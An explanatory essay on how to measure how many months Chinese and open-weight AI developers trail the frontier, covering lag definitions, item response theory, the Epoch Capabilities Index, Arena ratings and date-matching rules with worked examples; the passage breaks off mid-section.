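# Measuring how far AI followers trail the leaders, and what it costs to catch up

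## What it means for one AI developer to be behind another

A few companies build the strongest AI models, and other developers release models of similar strength some months later. Governments, investors and the developers themselves want to know how many months, but estimates often disagree. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), placed the model about 3 to 6 months behind the best in the world. A week after the release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed it about 8 months behind.

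DeepSeek and CAISI may both have calculated the gap correctly, because they measured different things. DeepSeek used standard reasoning tests, with the model set to its maximum reasoning effort. CAISI combined results from five fields, including cyber operations and software engineering, and used some tests that are not public. A model's lag in reasoning can differ by months from its lag across those five fields.

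### Tests, models and the frontier

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks (exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles) that evaluators use to score many models. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached. Outsiders can rarely test unreleased models, so published estimates mostly use the public frontier, which counts only released ones. A leader is a developer whose model sets the frontier, and a follower is one whose best model is below it.

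People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, by sending in text and getting text back. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what the developer must release to make this possible: the complete weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the tokenizer that cuts text into units, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

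Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can save a follower part of that compute.

### Who the followers are

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), published in *Fortune*, described the frontier in late November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By that description, the followers include some very rich American companies (xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) and all of China's developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) are the familiar Chinese names, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own model families. In November 2025, CAISI remarked on the growing number of Chinese companies at the front of open-weight development.

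American followers show no clear lead over Chinese ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. Among models released up to mid-August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, while the best models from xAI and Meta scored 156.2 and 155.2. The margins of error on these scores overlap.

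"Chinese" and "open-weight" are overlapping but distinct categories, though the terms are often used interchangeably. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to release models under open licences. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed, while gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model from OpenAI, one of the leaders. Companies also change their release policies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites Baidu, which dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, and Meta, which argued publicly for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes the publication of V4's weights as an exception to a recent Chinese drift towards closed release.

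Chinese models and open-weight models need separate lag estimates because, if the strongest Chinese developer stops publishing its weights, the open-weight lag may grow while China's lag stays the same. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. These averages cover different years, so the difference between them doesn't mean that open-weight developers are three months ahead of Chinese ones.

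Followers also differ in why they are behind. Many are what Epoch AI calls "compute-poor", with roughly a tenth of the computing power of a frontier company. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. xAI has had no such shortage, and seems to be behind because it uses its compute less effectively.

### Backward lag, forward lag and score gap

The word "gap" is used in three ways. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out that it covers two questions about time, one about the past and one about the future. The third use concerns scores, not time.

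Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year, from 140 in January to 146 in July and 152 the following January. In that second January, a follower releases a model that scores 146.

| Measure | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Backward lag | How long ago did the frontier stand where the follower stands now? | 6 months (July) |
| Score gap | How many points separate leader and follower on the same date? | 152 − 146 = 6 points |
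| Forward lag | How long will the follower need to reach today's frontier? | 9 months, if it gains 8 points a year |

The backward lag is a measurement, and it is what people usually mean by "lag" without an adjective. The word has the same meaning in the sections that follow. The forward lag is a forecast that depends on the follower's assumed speed. To gain 6 points, a follower needs nine months at 8 points a year, or six months at 12 points a year.

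A follower's forward lag is the backward lag it will have when it reaches the leader's current level. In the example, the frontier stood at 152 in January and the slower follower reaches 152 in October, so its forward lag in January and its backward lag in October are both nine months. A follower that improves more slowly than the leader will always have a forward lag longer than its backward lag, so a small backward lag can be falsely reassuring.

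When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the public frontier, by scaling01's calculation from ECI scores. Using trend lines fitted to the ECI scores, this backward lag was 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 by trend line. Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. Extending the trend of Chinese models, scaling01 expected one of them to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months from April, with a 90% band from about 9 to 14. Using Moonshot's own steeper trend, the forward lag was less than nine months.

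A forecast of this kind also assumes that the leaders carry on as before. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as distillation and smuggled chips. If American developers slowed down, the second part would presumably slow too, but a trend line through past releases doesn't show by how much.

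Lag and score gap can also move apart. When the frontier rises in a straight line,

score gap = points gained per year × lag in years.

The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. A follower that stayed six months behind would therefore have trailed by 3 points at the old rate and 7 at the new one, so its gap in score would have widened even though its lag in time had not changed.

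The formula holds only roughly because the real frontier moves in jumps. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But a week before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. A jump like this immediately widens the score gap but doesn't change how long ago the frontier was at 51.

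Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than points, because the zero point of a scale like the ECI is arbitrary. Adding a hundred points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing the gap in points. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Kimi K3 was also about 3 percent below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, which amounted to about five months of progress at the frontier.

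### Being close and being cheap

Lag is an amount of time. A follower's imitation cost is the money and compute it spends to reach a given level, and neither measure is a good predictor of the other.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of its open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Their ECI scores were about two points apart, and both fell just short of o3, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier. The two followers therefore had nearly the same lag, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times the 4.8 × 10²⁴ used for the Qwen model. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if it is five times too high, xAI used about twenty times as much compute as Alibaba.

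Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, was further behind the frontier than Grok 4 but used far less training compute. It scored slightly below a Google model from the end of March, which puts it almost nine months behind. Its training took an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Comparing the two developers by lag alone would make xAI look like the more impressive imitator, because it ignores this difference in compute.

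These figures cover only the final training runs. According to Epoch AI, companies like MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for the final run. The full cost of imitation therefore includes those experiments, even the failed ones.

### What to settle before calculating

Anyone estimating a lag has to decide whose lag to measure, which abilities to compare, whether to count unreleased models, and what date and running cost to use. Each choice can change the estimate, some by several months.

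A country's lag is the lag of its best model, whichever company made it. Between April and July 2026, the highest ECI score in China passed from Z.ai to Moonshot, then to Alibaba, then back to Moonshot. No single company kept up with the group's pace, so if China is five months behind, a typical leading Chinese developer is probably further behind.

How far one developer trails another depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of four months for general capability, six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Even two general indices can disagree. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but about seven months behind when matched to the first model with an equal or higher ECI score. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing efficient code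 for AI chips, by scaling01's reading of the benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Measuring a lag from release dates misses some of the leader's head start. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced in April. An estimate of when a capability first existed should use internal dates for both the leader and the follower, if they are known. For an estimate of when the public could use the capability, even April is too early, because Mythos Preview was released through a special project and not to the general public. Open-weight models may also be announced before their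 weights are available. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The measured lag also depends on which version of each model is tested. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the closed American models for their tests, so they compared Kimi K3 with versions that ordinary customers cannot get.

An estimate of a developer's lag depends on the date it is made, because the lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model. On 30 July 2026, DeepSeek's best model on the ECI was still V4 Pro, at a level the frontier had first reached almost twelve months before. The next day DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash, and its lag fell to less than eight months. Neither number describes the company well over the whole summer, which is a reason to average over a period or compare trends. Averages also change over time. In a 2026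 study reported by NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The last item on the list is running cost, which many estimates leave out. A model usually scores higher when it can think for longer, so a follower can make up some of its lag by spending more on each answer. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, matched older frontier models on reasoning only when it was allowed to think for longer. To account for this, CAISI capped the text a model could process per task, at one million weighted tokens in two of its tests, and published costs next to the scores. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability. For a user with a fixed budget, these cost differences may matter more than a month or two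 of lag.

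## Putting models on one capability scale

To measure a lag, an analyst has to score models from different years on the same scale. A single benchmark can provide that scale only for a short time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The competition problems separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but they don't separate GPT-4 from Meta's small Llama 3-8B, a clearly weaker model that also scored 1%, and they leave GPT-5's successors little room to improve. Epoch AI, which collected these scores, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right.

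Saturation also makes models compared on the same date look closer in capability than they are. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, the model scored 96% or 97% on three maths tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

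A common scale solves the problem by linking tests through models scored on more than one. GPT-4 links the school problems to the competition problems, and GPT-5 links the competition problems to FrontierMath. With enough of these links, an analyst can compare two models that were never scored on the same test.

### Item response theory, step by step

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. It jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. For AI, the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks.

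CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model (1PL). Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below. The curve flattens further out, so a model six units above a task's difficulty solves it 99.8% of the time, and a stronger model can hardly do better.

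Analysts estimate each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ from a table of which models solved which tasks. A computer searches for the values that fit the table best. Suppose an old model solves 88% of an easy test and 12% of a medium one, and the tasks within each test are equally hard. The easy test is then two units below the model's ability, and the medium test is two units above it. A new model solves 88% of the medium test, which puts it two units above that test and four units above the old model. The new model never took the easy test, but the formula predicts that it would score 99.8%.

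IRT can also fill gaps in the data. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its hacking benchmark and used IRT to estimate that the model would score 32% on the full set.

Only the difference θ − δ enters the formula, which is why a scale of this kind has no true zero.

The 1PL model assumes that a single ability accounts for an AI model's results on every kind of task. It also assumes that all tasks are equally sensitive to ability. A badly written question can violate this second assumption if strong models fail it as often as weak ones. CAISI says it chose 1PL because it is simple and predicts results well.

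The analyst still has to decide how much each test counts. For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. It weighted five fields equally and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. Maths therefore counted for a fifth of the total, however many maths tests there were.

### What a gap of 460 points means

Abilities on this scale are easiest to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under 1PL, the odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the gap between their abilities.

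CAISI publishes abilities as points that resemble chess ratings. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. The DeepSeek evaluation describes 200 points as three times the odds, which is the same scale after rounding. Hence

ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400).

CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so on any given task GPT-5.5 should have about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success.

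This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 succeeds 14 times as often. Take a task that DeepSeek solves 20% of the time. Its odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 14 gives 3.5, and odds of 3.5 correspond to a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 78%. For easier and harder tasks the same gap looks quite different:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 should solve it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
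| 1% of the time | 12% | 11 |
| 5% | 43% | 38 |
| 20% | 78% | 58 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The difference in success rates is close to its largest on the 20% task. On tasks that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, the same 460 points correspond to a difference of 9 percentage points.

Each of the two scores has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between about 11 and 18.

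The 14-fold odds ratio applies to single tasks, and average scores on a benchmark will usually show a smaller one. If DeepSeek solved half the tasks in a test 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, it would average 50%. By the formula, GPT-5.5 would solve the easy half almost always and the hard half 43% of the time, and would average 71%. The odds ratio between those two averages is only about 2.5, although it is 14 on every task. CAISI's results fit this pattern, since GPT-5.5's average scores on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking challenges imply 4 to 5 times DeepSeek's odds.

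### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many developers publish only a model's average score on a benchmark, with no record of which questions it got right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore adapted IRT to average scores, and Epoch AI uses their approach for the ECI. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and α is the benchmark's slope.

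The slope accounts for how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything within a narrow range of capability, so the slope is steep, while a wide mix of tasks makes it shallow. Test designers have to choose between the two because, as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, a wide mix covers more levels of capability but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

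Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The ten points roughly double the odds on WeirdML and multiply them by about eight on ARC-AGI. Unlike points on CAISI's scale, ECI points therefore don't convert into odds at a single rate.

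Ho and colleagues originally used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes the scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

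Epoch AI's current fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. The published score is the average of those values, with a 90% interval around it. The two anchor models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the bottom or top of a benchmark's range are weak evidence of ability.

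The fit does not use release dates or training compute data. This matters for lag estimates because it means the steady rise of the frontier on the ECI is a result, not an assumption of the method.

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new benchmark result can slightly change an old model's score. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index. Scores from different organisations can't be mixed either. Anthropic calculates its own ECI, and scaling01 had to use converted values to place Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale.

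The ECI has no hand-set weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though models would have answered no new questions. They also think their collection leans towards maths and reasoning. CAISI at least states its weights, while the ECI's implicit weights depend partly on which benchmarks people happened to build and run.

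### Whether one number can describe ability

Both scales treat a model's capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

A single number summarizes a model's capability fairly well. The statistical model's predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Capability scores also track the time horizon, a measure from outside the benchmark collection. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

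The remaining errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho et al. cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that most of the variation in benchmark scores comes from two components. One is close to general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", is a profile of strong coding with weak vision and maths.

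CAISI's results have a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, 199 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should have had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. But it scored slightly lower than DeepSeek on all three maths tests and on the science test FrontierScience. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, but a threefold advantage on every task should have put Opus ahead on at least one of these tests. Opus was well ahead on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, so its higher overall score mostly reflects its lead in those areas.

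One remedy is to fit a separate scale for each field. CAISI did this for cyber capabilities when it assessed GLM-5.2. The model performed like GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, but like Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber. Epoch AI publishes separate ECIs for maths, software engineering and cyber. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

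Another approach is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) used four, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This was less stable than using a single scale. Four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates when AI would overtake various groups of people by months or even years. For a general lag estimate, one number plus separate scores for the fields that matter seems the better compromise.

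Sources also disagree about whether equal distances on the ECI represent equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions set these distances, as they do for IQ, where 15 points at the top need not be the same increment as 15 points at the bottom. The objection is fair, and it matters most for measuring a score gap or drawing a straight trend line, since both assume that equal distances represent equal progress. Matching a follower to an earlier model with the same score requires only that the scale rank models correctly.

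### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company sets the weights by hand. For example, a test of long office projects counts for 15% and a test of questions about PDF documents for 5%.

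Artificial Analysis rates submissions for the office projects on a chess-like scale instead of giving them a percentage. To convert the rating for the index, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 200 rating points adds 1.5 points to the index, unless the model's rating is already below 500 or above 2,500.

A weighted average is easy to understand, and the company can choose tasks that resemble paid work. But it doesn't estimate difficulty, so a point on an easy test counts as much as a point on an equally weighted hard test. In June 2026, on version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 44. No formula converts those 11 points into odds of solving a task. Scores from version 4.1 also can't be compared with those from version 5.0.1, because changing the tests or weights changes the scale.

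The index also has a ceiling of 100, so progress looks slower as models approach it. To compare it with the ECI, scaling01 converted each index score to the logarithm of its odds (the logit), which stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 80 to 90 then counts for twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. This reduced the average error in predicting ECI scores by 37%. In scaling01's view, the index measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly, partly because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight in July 2026.

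### Arena ratings and the 2.7% gap

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measures which answers people prefer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena doesn't use an answer key, so a wrong answer can beat a correct one if it is more pleasant to read. Arena adjusts statistically for style, which should reduce this problem but doesn't measure whether an answer is right.

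Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. In the notation of *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), each model has a strength ζ, and model B beats model A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(ζ_A − ζ_B)).

Bradley-Terry is the 1PL formula with an opposing model in place of a task. Arena began with the Elo system from chess and switched to Bradley-Terry in 2023 because it gave much more stable ratings, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Like other methods that give each model a single score, Bradley-Terry can't represent a model that beats a stronger opponent on one kind of question and loses on the rest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how violations of Bradley-Terry's assumptions affect the rankings.

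Before publishing the strengths, Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings. It calls this step "purely cosmetic". A rating of 1,500 is therefore 500 points above a baseline Arena chose for convenience.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* overlooks this when it expresses the gap between the United States and China as a percentage. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464 gives 2.7%, and the report concludes that the gap "has effectively closed".

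With the same votes, the ratings would have been 503 and 464 and the gap 8.4% if Arena had added nothing in its cosmetic step. If it had added 10,000, the gap would have been 0.4%. The AI Index gives two percentages for a single 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models, 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the main text. One calculation probably divides by the higher rating and the other by the lower.

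Converting the points into expected wins avoids the problem. On the chess convention, 400 points mean odds of ten to one. A lead of 39 points gives odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to one, so the American model should win about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. The other Arena gaps in the AI Index convert in the same way:

| Arena comparison | Gap in points | Gap in the AI Index | Expected wins for the leader |
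|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |

Expressing a gap as a percentage of a rating makes even a large gap look small. A model that lost ten comparisons to Claude Opus 4.6 for every one it won would have a rating of about 1,103, and by the AI Index's method it would be only 36% behind.

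The figure becomes more misleading when people compare it with other percentages. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in May 2023. The older numbers are differences in benchmark scores, so comparing the 2.7% with them doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed.

A 56% win rate is still a narrow lead, and the AI Index is right that Arena's voters only slightly preferred the American model. But many questions people ask chatbots are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, and votes on those questions can't show which model would do better on a hard programming or hacking task. On both Arena's and CAISI's scales, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in odds, but these are the odds of winning a vote on Arena and of solving a task at CAISI. A 39-point gap on Arena therefore doesn't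 contradict a 460-point gap at CAISI.

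## Turning scores into months by matching release dates

Once models from different years share a scale, an analyst can convert a follower's score into a lag in four steps:

1. List the closed models by release date and keep only those that scored higher than every closed model before them. This list is the running best.
2. Find where the follower's score falls on the list.
3. Choose the date on which the frontier reached that score.
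4. Count the days from that date to the follower's release.

Most of this is mechanical, but choosing which frontier release date to compare against takes judgment. A frontier model almost never has exactly the follower's score, so the analyst needs a rule for matching the two. Depending on the rule, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was from about four to nearly eight months behind on the day it came out.

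### Where Kimi K2.6 falls on the frontier

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60 in the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used in May. The running best of closed models over the preceding year looked like this:

| Release date | Closed model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.13 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |
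| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 |

Kimi K2.6 falls between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

The list leaves out closed models that were behind the frontier when they came out. Kimi K2.6 also beat GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheaper OpenAI model that scored 148.74 and had come out only 34 days earlier. Matching K2.6 to that model would make it look one month behind the frontier, even though GPT-5.4 mini was itself behind the frontier.

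Leaving out a model that belongs on the list causes the opposite error. GPT-5 Pro is easy to overlook because it scored only 0.21 points more than GPT-5. Without it, the last frontier model that K2.6 beat would be GPT-5, and the lag would grow from 6.4 to 8.4 months.

### Five matching rules and their biases

The simplest rule is to count from the release of the last frontier model that the follower beat. For K2.6 that is GPT-5 Pro, which came out 195 days earlier, so the lag is 6.4 months. This tends to overstate the lag, because K2.6 is better than GPT-5 Pro and the leaders presumably reached K2.6's level some time after GPT-5 Pro came out.

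Another rule counts from the release of the first frontier model at least as good as the follower. For K2.6 that is Gemini 3 Pro, which was 153 days old when K2.6 came out, so the lag is 5.0 months. This rule tends to understate the lag, because Gemini 3 Pro was already almost two points better than K2.6 and the leaders had probably passed K2.6's level earlier. But it's the right rule for finding when the public could first use a closed model at least as good as K2.6. yaroslavvb uses it for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index.

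K2.6's score is 43% of the way from GPT-5 Pro's to Gemini 3 Pro's, so interpolation picks the date 43% of the way through the 42 days between those two models' releases. That date is 25 October 2025, which gives a lag of 177 days, or 5.8 months. This assumes that the leaders improved steadily between the two releases, which outsiders can't check.

An analyst can also fit a trend line to the whole frontier and read off the date when the line reached the follower's score. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, K2.6 scored 151.00. Epoch AI's trend line for frontier models reached that level around 31 August 2025, 232 days (7.6 months) before K2.6's release. This lag is longer than the 6.4-month estimate, which was supposed to be too high, because frontier models were scoring below the trend line that autumn. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored 150.3 in the same edition, but the line was at 152.4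 when the model was released.

scaling01 prefers trend lines because they favour neither side and can show whether a gap is growing or shrinking. He fits one line to the leaders and another to the followers, which also smooths out an unusually good or bad release by a follower. The result depends on the kind of curve the analyst fits, though, and a straight line can hide a sudden change of pace.

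The remaining rule allows for statistical ties by treating the follower as having caught up with any frontier model that isn't clearly better. In the September edition, K2.6 has a 90% interval from 149.4 to 152.6, and Gemini 3 Pro has one from 151.3 to 155.1. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 9% chance that K2.6 is really better than Gemini 3 Pro, and a chance below 1% that it is better than GPT-5.2 Pro. With a cut-off of 5%, K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro led the frontier until 10 December 2025, so that was the last day on which K2.6 would have tied with the leader. K2.6 was released 131 days, or 4.3 months, later.

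| Rule | Date of the match | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line (September scores) | about 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |
| Last frontier model beaten | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Interpolation | about 25 October 2025 | 5.8 months |
| First frontier model not beaten | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Statistical tie (September scores, approximate) | 10 December 2025 | 4.3 months |

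The tie rule always resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. The uncertainty that lets K2.6 tie with Gemini 3 Pro also means that K2.6 isn't clearly better than GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, because GPT-5's score of 150 lies inside K2.6's interval. Resolving the uncertainty in the leaders' favor would produce a much longer lag from the same data.

The tie rule also favors followers that haven't been tested much. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max scored 143.8 in the September edition, with a 90% interval extending up to 157.8. GPT-5, which led the frontier when Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, scored six points higher. Qwen3-Max's interval is so wide that the tie rule would still give it a lag of zero. By the first-model-not-beaten rule, it was almost six months behind.

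For most purposes, the best choice is probably to report a range from the last model beaten to the first model not beaten, with the interpolated date as a central estimate. The range for K2.6 is 5.0 to 6.4 months. A trend line is more useful for comparing groups of developers over a year or more.

### Open-weight models in early 2026

The best-known recent estimate, a four-month average lag for open-weight models in early 2026, uses the tie rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the number of days since that date.

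To decide which differences were significant, Epoch AI used the bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data used. It built new datasets by drawing scores at random, with replacement, from all its benchmark results, so some scores appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. It then refitted the ECI to each dataset and compared the open-weight model with earlier frontier models. If the open-weight model scored higher than a frontier model in at least 5% of the datasets, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

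Both scores in each comparison came from the same dataset. This matters because redrawing the data can raise or lower many models' scores together. Pairing the scores cancels out any shift that affects both models equally.

The result depends heavily on the 5% cut-off. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the frontier model, the average lag rose from four months to six.

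Epoch AI also measured the score gap, which was 8 points on average, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Calculating it needs no matching rule, since the analyst only has to subtract the best open-weight score from the best score overall on each date. It can therefore serve as a check on the lag. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

to gain 8 points, and between 6.0 and 9.4 months to gain 7 to 11 points. This fits the strict estimate of six months better than the headline estimate of four. Four months of frontier progress is worth fewer than 5 points, so the tie rule in effect forgives the open-weight models about 3 of the 8 points.

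The daily method is simple enough to repeat by hand from Epoch AI's table of scores. Counting from the first frontier model not beaten, the lag develops as follows:

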